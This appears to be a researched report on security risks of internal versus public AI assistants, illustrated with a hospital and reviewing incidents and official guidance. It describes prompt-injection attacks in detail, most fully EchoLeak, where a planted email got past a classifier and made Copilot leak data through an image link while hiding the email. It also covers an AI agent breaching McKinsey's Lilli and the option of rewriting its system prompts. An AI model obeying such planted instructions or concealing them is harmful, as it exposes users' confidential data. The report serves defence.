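The consultancy McKinsey built an AI platform called Lilli so that its employees could chat with a model, analyse documents and search decades of the firm's research. In February 2026 CodeWall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, directed an AI agent at Lilli from the open internet. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* says that the agent started with no password or inside knowledge, and that within two hours it could read and change the entire production database. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the attack used $20 worth of AI processing. The Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws* reports that Price is the company's only employee.

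The agent began by finding public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, the addresses at which software accepts requests from other programs. Most required a login, but 22 did not. One of the 22 saved users' searches in the database. Its developers had protected the search terms with parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection. But each term had a label, and the software pasted the labels directly into the database command. The database's error messages repeated these labels, which alerted the agent to the flaw. After 15 more attempts, the agent was getting real data from the database.

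CodeWall says it could access 46.5 million chat messages, stored as plain text, in a tool that consultants used to discuss strategy, mergers and clients' finances. It also lists 3.68 million passages from the knowledge base and 728,000 files. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that only the file names were visible and the files themselves were never at risk. The 57,000 user accounts outnumber McKinsey's roughly 43,000 employees. Nobody has explained the difference, but some accounts may belong to contractors or former employees. A hospital should know which of these people can log in to its own staff assistant.

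McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) says that the firm fixed the problem within hours. The firm's investigation, with help from an outside forensics company, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, explains how both accounts could be true by distinguishing between what an intruder could have reached, what they opened and what they took. CodeWall emphasises what was reachable, while McKinsey addresses what was opened. CodeWall published no screenshots or other proof of how much its agent retrieved, so 46.5 million is best read as the number of messages an intruder could have reached.

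It is less clear whether McKinsey had authorised the test. DHInsights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) places it within the firm's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outside researchers to examine designated systems and report what they find. Price considers that following the programme's policy counted as authorisation. Kiledjian replies that no published source confirms that Lilli's production system was designated. Price had asked for high-profile organisations with such a policy, and the agent suggested McKinsey partly because it had one. The case is therefore evidence of how little an attack can cost, but not of how many people want a consultancy's messages. At the break-even example's invented price of $5 per record, four records would cover the $20, but not the cost of building the agent.

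D'Angelo, in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure*, argues that this was a failure of ordinary application security rather than of a model, which seems right. Training the model to refuse requests would have made no difference, because the agent's attack did not depend on the model's responses. A permission check in the retriever would not have helped either, because the agent reached the database without going through the retriever. Restricting the database account's permissions might have helped. An endpoint that saves searches only needs permission to add a line to one list, and if its account had been limited to that, the same flaw would have exposed very little.

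The agent could also have changed Lilli's system prompts, which were in the same database. An attacker could have rewritten them to make the assistant put confidential details into its answers, which consultants might then have copied into documents for clients. CodeWall says such a change would leave no trace in the logs. Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because some organisations record changes to their databases. A hospital could store its system prompt separately from the application's everyday data and have the software alert someone whenever the prompt changes.

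McKinsey's *Information security overview* describes staff escorting visitors to an area that holds no confidential client information. McKinsey also had Lilli tested, but Price says that neither the firm's own tools nor outside testers found the flaw in more than two years. CodeWall tried a widely used free scanner, which also missed the flaw.

CodeWall soon reported similar failures at two of McKinsey's rivals. CodeWall says its agent found an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that ran database commands without a login and gave access to 3.17 trillion rows of data. CodeWall's *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* says the agent got into a Bain platform called Pyxis in 18 minutes. The website was sending every visitor's browser a file that contained a working username and password. AI Directory's *Hacker says it accessed Bain Pyxis AI tool using public code* reports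 that Bain fixed the flaws within two days of hearing about them but disputes CodeWall's description of the platform and the size of the problem.

CodeWall's results at three large firms within a few weeks suggest that Lilli was not an isolated case. However, CodeWall was advertising a service and chose which results to publish, so nobody can estimate from them how many staff tools are open to strangers. Pyxis was also not strictly a staff tool, because Bain had deliberately given outsiders access, as a hospital does with agency nurses or a partner clinic. The nearly 10,000 AI conversations the agent could access included some by employees of Bain's clients, who were asking about their competitors.

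### Who writes what the tool reads

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers office workers' questions using their own email, files and meetings. Only signed-in employees can question it. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an employee an email and waiting for the employee to use Copilot. The outsider didn't need a password, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the method.

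Aim's researchers worded the email as an ordinary request to its recipient, and it got past a classifier meant to detect prompt injections. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, the application retrieved the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's hidden instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its reply. A filter meant to remove outside links did not recognise the form of this one. The employee's software then tried to load the image automatically, which would send the details to whoever controlled the address.

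As a further safeguard, Microsoft let Copilot display images only from a list of approved sites. But a Microsoft service on the list would fetch material from other sites on request, so it could pass the details on to the attacker. The email also contained an instruction not to mention it. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim published it, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of its kind, but *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar earlier attack, which a researcher reported in February 2024. An email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. The attack worked only if the employee clicked the link, and Microsoft did not fix the flaw until July.

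EchoLeak confirms that attackers can use the route in the third column of the OWASP scoring, where the staff assistant reads outside email. It also complicates the case for controls outside the model, since the link filter and the list of approved sites were both ordinary software and both failed. However, engineers can remove a service from a list and be sure that attackers can no longer use it, whereas a classifier that has learned to catch one email may still miss the next.

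More flaws of this kind have appeared since. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one that the security company Varonis found in Copilot's search function. When an employee clicked on a link prepared by an attacker, the search opened under the employee's login with the attacker's text already in it. Combined with two older kinds of website flaw, this could expose emails, meeting details, private files and one-time login codes. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) lists another Copilot flaw that Varonis found and Microsoft patched in August. It also involved a crafted web address.

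Varonis rated SearchLeak critical, while Microsoft scored it 6.5 out of 10 because it needed a click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026). The need for a click hinders an attacker who wants a particular person's data more than one who will accept any employee's. Suppose each employee has a 1% chance of clicking. An attacker who writes to 300 employees has a 95% chance of at least one click (1 − 0.99^300), while one who needs a particular doctor's inbox has a 1% chance with each message. The real click rate may be higher, because the link leads to a genuine Microsoft site. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warns that filters may struggle to detect the link for the same reason.

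The privilege-drop rule would have stopped EchoLeak from reaching internal files once the outsider's email entered the model's context. It would have stopped SearchLeak only if the software had treated a question that arrived in a link as text from an outsider. Designers could easily overlook that, because the question box seems to be the one place where only staff write. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations, though Copilot can then miss relevant information.

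### A stolen staff computer

Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.34 billion on 29 October 2026, and the FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) bases its account on the company's incident report. In June an engineer installed a tampered copy of a common programming tool. Binance's security team noticed, replaced his computer and reset his passwords, but by then the attackers had learned what his job was and who his colleagues were.

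In September the attackers offered another engineer a job. They put him through two interviews and had him download a test assignment with malicious software hidden in it onto his work computer. On 20 October they used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' computers. One of these, which belonged to the man they had targeted in June, held a token that let them install software on Binance's systems. Nine days later they used this access to move the money.

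Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the victim's AI tool the only new element of the attack (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*). The fake recruiter, malicious file, reused passwords and overly broad permission were all familiar, and none of them required an AI model. Segal also thinks this is the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what attackers can do with a victim's own AI.

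The argument is persuasive but incomplete, because Binance has not said what the tool was or how the attackers used it, according to HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews*. They may have asked it for information, had it run commands or planted text for it to read, and each would require a different control. Binance has since rebuilt its internal AI tools and access controls, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). That suggests it found something wrong with them, although it also rebuilt the affected wallet system. The attackers also wanted money rather than records.

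The attackers were working from a real employee's computer, so a staff assistant that only checks whether a request comes from staff would have accepted them. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), a lawyer, argues in an *AI & LAW* column on the theft that a company must check both who has logged in and whether the task is one it has allowed. Lee recommends separate permissions for reading data and changing it, and for writing a message and sending it. These would limit a thief on a stolen computer and a dishonest employee equally, which is useful because the two can look identical in the logs.

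### Misuse by employees

None of these cases involved a dishonest employee, so they can't be used to estimate how often staff misuse these tools. But the formula for repeated attempts on a model also applies to repeated chances of misuse by staff. If each of the 7,000 users of a staff tool like ChatEHR had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing it in a given year (an invented figure), the hospital should expect seven cases a year, and the chance of having none would be about 0.1%. For a year without misuse to be more likely than not, each user's chance would have to be below about 1 in 10,000. At the 1 in 1,000 rate, a clinic with 50 employees would have a 95% chance of a year without misuse. With thousands of users, it may therefore be unreasonable to assume that nobody will misuse the tool, even if trusting each person individually is quite reasonable.

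Employees can also see things they shouldn't without bypassing any control. In many organisations, some files are overshared, meaning more people can open them than need to. A manager might save a list of disciplinary cases in a folder that the whole hospital can read. This may do no harm for years, because nobody outside the manager's office knows the folder exists. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot can read any email or file that its user can. Such an assistant searches by meaning, so a clerk who asks about a colleague's absence might receive the list without looking for it.

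A permission check does not prevent this, because the clerk has permission to open the files. The mistake was in the sharing settings, but it was harder to notice when finding such files meant opening folders one by one. The assistant can now search them all in response to a single question. Before connecting an assistant, a hospital could sign in with a junior clerk's account, ask about salaries, complaints and well-known patients, and fix the sharing settings on any document that should not have come back. This test will also find files that the clerk could already have opened without AI.

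The main protection against deliberate misuse is deterrence, which depends on someone reading the logs, as in the earlier example of the bribed clerk, and on the logs recording the right person's name. According to CodeWall, Bain's activity log contained 36,869 login tokens, stored next to the email addresses of the employees they belonged to. Each token was valid for a year, and anyone who read the log could have used the tokens to act as those employees. A clerk with access to such a log could look up a record under a colleague's name, and the colleague might be blamed.

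The threat of punishment can also delay the discovery of outside attacks. Segal points out that an employee who suspects a fake interview has to admit to job hunting on a company laptop to report it. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance, but employees anywhere have the same incentive to stay silent. The proposed remedy is to promise in advance that nobody will be punished for reporting such a mistake. A hospital could combine that promise with strict penalties for looking up a neighbour's records, as long as staff understood the difference.

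### Are staff tools the more dangerous kind?

Some would argue that internal tools deserve stronger protection than public ones because they hold more data behind fewer controls. The point about data is convincing. With proper permission checks, the hospital's public assistant can reveal only one patient's record to each person who passes the identity check, while the staff assistant may be able to reach thousands. If an attack succeeds with probability p and exposes R records when it does, the average loss is p × R records. A staff assistant that could lose 3,000 records at once is therefore the greater risk unless attacks on it succeed less than one three-thousandth as often as attacks that obtain a single record from the public assistant.

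These cases give less support to the claim about fewer controls. Most of Lilli's endpoints required a login, and Copilot had three separate safeguards against an attack like EchoLeak. Even CodeWall describes most of what Bain exposed to the internet as properly secured. The weaknesses were specific gaps that the owners had either not found or not thought to look for. A designer who believes that only staff can reach a tool has less reason to look for such gaps, but there is no direct evidence that this belief caused any of them.

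The usual reply is right that logins, contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal deter employees in a way that nothing deters an anonymous visitor. But these measures don't deter CodeWall's agent, the sender of an email or a thief on an engineer's laptop, since none of them has a job at the organisation to lose.

Researchers discovered most of these flaws in staff tools and reported them before any known harm, while the documented thefts of personal data at Instagram and through Drift involved services built for the public. Criminals may find staff tools less attractive or harder to reach. They may also succeed without anyone noticing, since a victim of EchoLeak would have seen only a broken image. There isn't enough evidence to tell which explanation is right, so we can't assume that every staff tool is riskier than every public one. The number of records an attacker could reach through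 a tool is a better guide to its risk than whether it was built for staff or the public.

### What survives of the trusted-staff assumption

An organisation can still reasonably assume that most users of a staff tool are honest, that most of the rest can be deterred, and that it can identify its users if its logins work. The assumption that everything the tool reads comes from staff is wrong for any assistant that handles letters or email. The hospital can test whether outsiders can reach the tool, and should test again after every update.

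| Assumption | What to check before relying on it | What still protects the data if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff can reach the tool | Send a request to every endpoint from outside without logging in; look for passwords in code the website sends to browsers; close former employees' accounts | A database account for each endpoint that can do only that endpoint's job |
| Only staff write what it reads | List every source of text, including links that fill in the question; send a harmless test instruction through each | Limits on where replies and tools can send data; fewer privileges after reading outside text |
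| Staff will not misuse it | Search from a junior account for overshared files; confirm that logs name the right person and that someone reads them | Access limited to current patients; a daily cap on how many patients each user can look up |

Most of the checks in the middle column take little effort, and some need no knowledge of AI. The hospital would probably learn more by spending an afternoon sending requests to its own endpoints than by debating how trustworthy its nurses are.

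If the checks succeed, the hospital can reasonably relax some controls. It could let clinicians ask hundreds of questions a day and leave out a filter that rejects unusual wording, because the filter's false alarms would mostly affect clinicians with legitimate questions. It has much less reason to relax the limits on what the assistant's account can read or where its replies can go, because those limits also apply to people the hospital never decided to trust.

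## Official guidance, sector rules and published threat models

Standards bodies, cybersecurity agencies and regulators have published documents on how to protect AI applications or the records behind them. A hospital that wants to relax some controls for its staff can check whether these documents support doing so. They reflect what experts agree on, but tests like those with adaptive attackers are needed to show that the recommended controls work.

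A regulator could set stricter requirements when an organisation expects a stronger attacker, holds more sensitive data or opens its application to the public. Which of these factors applies matters for the two hospital assistants. Most of the requirements below get stricter with the sensitivity of the data or with public exposure. None of the documents bases its requirements on what an attacker stands to gain, though the EU's rules for finance require some firms to run tests that imitate real attackers.

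### One baseline for every user

The closest thing to a general standard is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) from ETSI, a European standards organisation. ETSI published a first version, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted the current one, EN 304 223, as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own. Estonia's version took effect on 31 December 2025, and its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no associated directive or regulation. The standard therefore binds only organisations that choose to follow it or promise a customer that they will.

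ETSI's baseline has no levels and puts employees and consumers into a single group, "End-users", so a nurse and an anonymous website visitor are in the same category. ETSI created the group mainly to identify people whom developers and operators should inform and protect. Two recommendations treat users as possible attackers, and both apply in the same way to all users. Under these, developers should check that a model's outputs don't let users work out its training data or gain unintended influence over the system.

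Whoever controls the data must ensure that the system's use is "appropriate to the sensitivity of the data it was trained on". Read literally, this misses most of the risk in a RAG application, because the hospital never trained the model on its patients' records. Another provision covers much of this gap by requiring that an AI system have only the permissions its function requires when it interacts with other systems or data sources. A public assistant whose account can read every patient's appointments would fail this requirement, and a staff assistant with equally broad access probably would too.

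One provision depends on public exposure. Developers who offer an API (a connection that lets other software use the system) to outside customers or collaborators must apply controls against attacks through it, such as limiting the rate of requests. There is no equivalent provision for staff tools.

Operators may also weigh the cost of controls and their own tolerance for risk. Two hospitals with the same records and likely attackers could therefore both follow the standard and end up with quite different protection. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, also leaves the choice to each organisation and asks for a dedicated risk analysis to identify suitable measures.

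Operators *shall* log what the system and its users do, but are only told that they *should* analyse the logs. This matters for the staff assistant because a hospital could meet the mandatory part with logs that nobody reads, and a clerk offered $500 for a record would then run little risk of being caught.

Older international advice links data to attackers more directly. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) and its partners in other countries published on 27 November 2023, asks providers to recognise that the type and sensitivity of a system's data can affect the system's value as a target. The guidelines are not law, and they are aimed mainly at providers who use hosted models or outside APIs, a group that includes many hospitals.

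By that reasoning, the two hospital assistants are equally valuable targets if they can reach the same records. Data sensitivity is therefore a useful substitute for attacker motivation when an organisation knows little about its attackers. It works less well for an individual attacker with a personal motive. For example, a physiotherapy clinic's appointment list is not especially sensitive, but a violent man could use it to find his former wife.

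### A hospital, a shop and a law firm

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (May 2025) suggests measures for several example deployments to help organisations apply the first version of the standard. One example, the "Chatbot App", is an application that an organisation builds on an outside provider's model "for internal and customer use". It covers a large company's customer service, a small retailer's shopping assistant, a hospital that gives health advice and books appointments, and a council that handles planning applications. The guide makes the same suggestions for all four, although few people would put much effort into stealing a shop's product recommendations.

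Where the suggestions differ, the reason is usually the type of model or the size of the organisation. For instance, ETSI suggests that a chatbot's developer adopt a formal risk management framework, but considers this inapplicable to a small team working with an openly available model. Such a team can describe its risk assessments on a wiki page instead. The small-team example includes a law firm that combines the model with its confidential casework. An opponent in a lawsuit would want those files just as much regardless of the firm's size.

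The definition of "regularly" does vary with risk. It can mean continuously to weekly for high-risk systems, and quarterly or yearly for lower-risk ones. The hospital has to decide which applies.

The guide also recommends input validation "to prevent prompt injection attacks". "Prevent" is too strong, because filters fared poorly against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

### Two assistants in an Irish government department

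*Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE), is the closest match to the hospital's problem. Its guidelines for public bodies are "advisory rather than mandatory" and include two worked examples of how an organisation might choose controls in proportion to its situation.

In the first, a department gives 500 employees a browser-based assistant. It reads only what they type, paste or upload, and cannot open their mailboxes or shared files. Staff sign in with multifactor authentication, and a policy forbids submitting case files or personal data. The security team reviews the logs every month.

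NCSC-IE warns that documents from outside may carry indirect prompt injections, and tells staff to upload only documents whose full contents they have inspected. This is hard to do, because a file can include hidden text, tracked changes and metadata, and a clerk with forty letters to summarise will probably not look for them. In this example the worst result is limited, because the assistant has no access to other files. If a hospital copied the same instruction but gave its staff assistant access to patient records, a missed line of hidden text could do far more damage.

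The second example has both a public and an internal assistant. A department that answers several hundred thousand enquiries a year builds one system with two versions. The public version answers general questions without asking people to sign in, and the internal one helps caseworkers find and apply policy. They differ like this:

| | Public version | Internal version |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | None | Multifactor authentication, with access according to role |
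| What it can retrieve | Information cleared for public release | The same, plus internal guidance |
| Personal data and live case files | Excluded | Excluded |
| Limits on use | Rate limits, abuse detection and protection against flooding | Rules on prohibited uses, which staff learn in training |
| Monitoring | Attempts to get past restrictions, abuse and unsafe content | Use outside the agreed scope |

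The department puts the public part in a separate security zone, so an intruder who takes it over cannot reach the knowledge base or the internal system. Outside testers try to get internal documents through the public version. Only authorised people can add documents to either version, and software strips out content that could act as an injection.

NCSC-IE says the level of control depends on how much the organisation has built itself, how much data the system can reach, how serious the effects of its answers are, and whether it is open to the public "and therefore to adversarial use". The incidents at McKinsey and Microsoft show that outsiders can also attack a tool that was never open to them, so keeping a tool closed to the public does not rule out adversarial use.

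Neither assistant in the example can retrieve personal data, so a failure of the internal version would expose only some guidance for caseworkers. A hospital can copy this arrangement for general questions about parking or visiting hours, but its hardest problem is the clinician's assistant, which is of little use without patients' records. The example therefore supports lighter controls on a staff tool that holds nothing very sensitive, but not on one that can open thousands of charts.

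### Unfinished American guidance

NIST is preparing overlays for SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security controls. Each overlay adapts the catalogue to a particular use of AI. The project page is *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026). NIST renamed the project on 20 October 2026 because an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". On that date, the page listed a concept paper from August 2025 and an outline from January 2026, but no draft overlay for public comment.

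The outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. In it, NIST (2026) planned five reports, the third covering assistants based on language models, and aimed to complete the series in 2027. NIST explains that organisations will be free to use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

In the overlays, NIST assumes that the organisation has rated its system "moderate impact" and already has the controls for that rating. The rating measures the damage a breach would do, so it depends on the data the system holds, not on who might attack it. A hospital that thinks losing all its records would do more than moderate damage should start with more controls than NIST assumes. NIST has asked for comments on this assumption and intends to revisit it.

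One of the outline's two examples is CV-screening software, which takes in text from the public even though its users are an organisation's own recruiters. The proposed controls include giving "users, services, models, and pipelines" the minimum access rights, so the model needs its own permissions, separate from those of the person using it.

The planned overlay for language models may suit staff tools better than public ones. Abaya, who summarises the concept paper for the technology company Pellera, describes the overlay's use case as "internal business augmentation", such as summarising documents, and mentions retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A hospital with a public assistant might have to adapt the overlay.

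### OWASP's guide and checklist

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* introduces a free guide of more than 300 pages, which over 170 authors update continuously. It has no fixed edition, so a hospital that cites it in a contract should save a dated copy. Readers answer questions about a system to identify which threats apply, then look up controls for each. One question applies to both hospital assistants: "What can the model read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges?"

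For audits, OWASP AI Exchange directs readers to the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist with three levels that match those of OWASP's older standard for ordinary applications. Version 4 of the older standard, from 2019, reserved its highest level for the most critical applications, including those that hold sensitive medical data. If AISVS applies its levels in the same way, the nurse's assistant and the patient's assistant both belong at the highest level, because both would hold such data.

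### Health care and finance

Sector rules have more force than any of this guidance. The HIPAA Security Rule, which the US health department issued in 2003, requires American hospitals to protect electronic health information against "reasonably anticipated" threats. Hospitals may consider their size, their technical capabilities, the cost of each measure, and the probability and seriousness of the risks, but the rule gives no scale for rating an attacker's motivation. A large hospital that has already dismissed employees for looking up neighbours' records could hardly argue that it did not anticipate another case.

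The HIPAA rule has no lighter category for internal tools. It limits access to "persons or software programs" with access rights, so the hospital has to consider the assistant's account as well as the nurse's. Hospitals must regularly review records of system activity, which ETSI only recommends. They must also penalise staff who break the security policies. For the public assistant, a companion privacy rule requires the hospital to verify the identity of people it doesn't know before giving them health information. The legal duties differ because staff and patients are entitled to different things, but both sets allow for the possibility that users may be harmful.

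In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Supervisors select some firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing, normally at least every three years. The testers study which attackers threaten the firm, then imitate their methods against its live systems. This requirement comes closest to basing the depth of a test on attackers' capability.

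However, supervisors select the firms by their importance to the financial system and their technological risk, not by how attractive their records are. The tests concentrate on functions whose failure would seriously disrupt the firm. A bank's payment system clearly qualifies, but an assistant that helps staff search customer files may not, because the bank could manage without it for a week. A thief might still learn more from the assistant than from the payment system. DORA makes no exception for staff tools, so a bank can ask to include the assistant in the test.

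| | Date and force | What makes the demands stricter | Are staff tools treated differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI baseline | December 2025, voluntary | Sensitive data; outside access to an API | No |
| NCSC-IE guidelines | 2026, advisory | Public exposure, data access, seriousness of effects, and how much the organisation built | Yes |
| NIST overlays | Outline from January 2026, voluntary | Harm from a breach | Not settled |
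| HIPAA Security Rule | 2003, law | Probability and seriousness of risks, weighed against cost and size | No lighter category, but extra duties towards staff |
| DORA | Applied from January 2025, law | The firm's importance; for selected firms, real attackers' methods | No |

### A threat model for a health assistant

General guidance leaves each organisation to write its own threat model, and a published example shows how much work remains after applying the usual method. Nagaraja and Bahsi, whose diagram of a health assistant appeared at the start, based their 2025 model on openCHA, an open-source design for health assistants. To keep patient data under the hospital's control, they changed the design so that the language model runs on the organisation's own systems instead of an outside company's, and the patient database sits inside the system.

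They divided threats into three groups: conventional attacks such as stealing a password, attacks on machine-learning models, and "conversational" attacks such as prompt injection. Most of the list came from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI, with additions from OWASP. For lack of space, they published the results of their STRIDE analysis for only one element of each type:

| Element | Some of the threats |
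|---|---|
| The user, who may be a patient or a doctor | Reused or stolen passwords; malware on the user's computer; employees who misuse their access |
| Questions on their way to the web application | Direct prompt injection; interception; questions designed to bring out a patient's details |
| The language model | Indirect prompt injection; a fake update to the model; harmful code in its answers |
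| The store of prompts and intermediate results | Altered data; weak encryption; weak access controls |

Nagaraja and Bahsi's model has a clear advantage over the assumptions of the staff assistant's designer because it treats everything a user sends to the application as untrusted, whether the user is a doctor or a patient. It also counts dishonest employees as possible attackers.

But the paper does not rank the threats. It lists a fake model update alongside a reused password without estimating the likelihood or harm of either, though a former husband could easily try an old password and would not know how to forge an update. The paper mentions an earlier model, by Tete, that used a scoring scheme called DREAD, but criticises that model for not linking threats to particular components. A hospital needs threats to be both ranked and linked to components.

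The analysis covers attackers' access and knowledge but includes almost nothing about their motives. It describes the people who might attempt prompt injection as registered users "with malicious intent" or outsiders with stolen accounts, who understand how the application structures its requests. It does not distinguish attackers who want one record from those who want all of them, although the two call for different controls.

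The method also affects which category a threat is listed under. This version of STRIDE considers only spoofing and repudiation for people, so Nagaraja and Bahsi list employees who steal data under repudiation (denying something one has done). That category draws attention to audit logs, so an analyst who followed it too closely might forget to limit how many charts an employee can open.

Their suggestions on prompt injection are the weakest part. They propose filtering incoming questions and training the model further, and leave a full set of countermeasures to later work. Adaptive attackers have beaten both kinds of defence. The published sample leaves out the step where the application fetches a patient's data from the hospital's records, where a permission check would help most. The omission may be due only to the page limit.

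A hospital could improve the model by adding three columns: who would gain, what they would need, and how many records they could reach. For the reused password, the entries might be a former husband or a fraudster, a password from an old breach, and whatever records that account can open. For the fake update, they might be a criminal group or a state service, the ability to break into a supplier, and every record. These entries would be judgements, like the OWASP scores, but other people could at least see them and disagree.

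### How independent are the experts?

Many of these documents recommend the same measures, especially limited permissions, logging and testing before launch. The documents borrow from each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

Much of this guidance comes from overlapping sources, so a hospital that finds the same recommendation in five documents may have found the opinion of only two or three groups. The ETSI standard grew out of a voluntary British code of practice. The UK government commissioned Sotiropoulos to write *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which explains how to apply the code, and officials from Britain's NCSC reviewed each draft. ETSI's own guide opens with nearly the same words as that guide. David C, who works for the NCSC, arranges his advice on prompt injection to match the ETSI standard, and NCSC-IE built its guidelines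 around the same standard. ETSI also lists OWASP AI Exchange among its references, and OWASP AI Exchange has contributed 70 pages to each of two international standards in preparation.

Borrowing gives the documents similar terms, so work done for one counts towards another. But it can also spread mistakes, and confidence in checking input for prompt injections may be an example.

Following a standard does not show that an application is secure. A hospital can prove that it wrote a threat model, trained its staff and tested the assistant, and still have missed an endpoint that needs no login. OWASP AI Exchange warns that evaluation "characterizes behaviour; it does not prove correctness", and that results depend on the model version, the settings and the attacks the testers considered.

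Limiting permissions is justified by how a permission check works, regardless of how many experts recommend it, but justifying a particular filter requires tests.

### When a language model is the wrong choice

ETSI and David C both accept that some risk will remain whatever an organisation does, but they draw different conclusions. In advice published on 8 December 2025, the day ETSI adopted its standard, David C wrote that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

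ETSI warns that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" despite controls. When developers cannot resolve a threat, they must tell the organisation that runs the system, which must then tell its users. No provision requires the organisation to stop running the system. Telling users does little for a patient whose record is in the knowledge base, because other people can still use the assistant to look for information about her even if she avoids it.

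The guidance leaves room for deciding against AI. ETSI requires an assessment before an organisation decides to create a system, and its guide suggests considering a simpler algorithm for tasks such as summarising text. NCSC-IE refers public bodies to a separate framework for deciding whether AI is the right solution. But one item on its own checklist is whether the organisation has formally recorded the "conclusion to proceed with AI", and the organisation goes ahead in both of its examples. Its stated purpose is to enable innovation "rather than constrain it". A team that follows such a checklist will probably spend more time choosing controls than deciding whether to build the assistant.

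David C suggests judging the possible harm from prompt injection by what an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, though he does not define how much risk is too much. If a public assistant's account can read every appointment, an attacker could read them all too, which no hospital would accept. If the account can open only the record of the visitor who has confirmed her identity, the worst case is that she reads her own record, so the same model would be reasonable to use.

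Some AI applications need wide access to data to do their job. For example, hospital managers might want an assistant that searches every patient's record for safety problems and also reads complaints, which anyone can submit. The hospital could split the work between two systems, so that the one reading complaints cannot open records. If that would make the assistant useless, ordinary search software with a trained analyst may be the better choice.

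The main argument against refusing is that people may use AI anyway. A doctor without an approved assistant might paste a patient's history into a public chatbot, where none of the hospital's controls apply. NCSC-IE gives this as one reason for approving a tool, and recommends checking monthly whether staff have moved to it. A hospital that rejects an assistant should therefore find out what its staff wanted it for and offer them another way to do that work.

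A hospital might also wait for better defences before connecting its records, but David C's history of SQL injection is discouraging. Researchers described that flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and safer designs became normal only after a decade of breaches, even though SQL injection has a complete fix. A hospital that connects its records now should choose a design it would accept even if prompt injection is never completely fixed.
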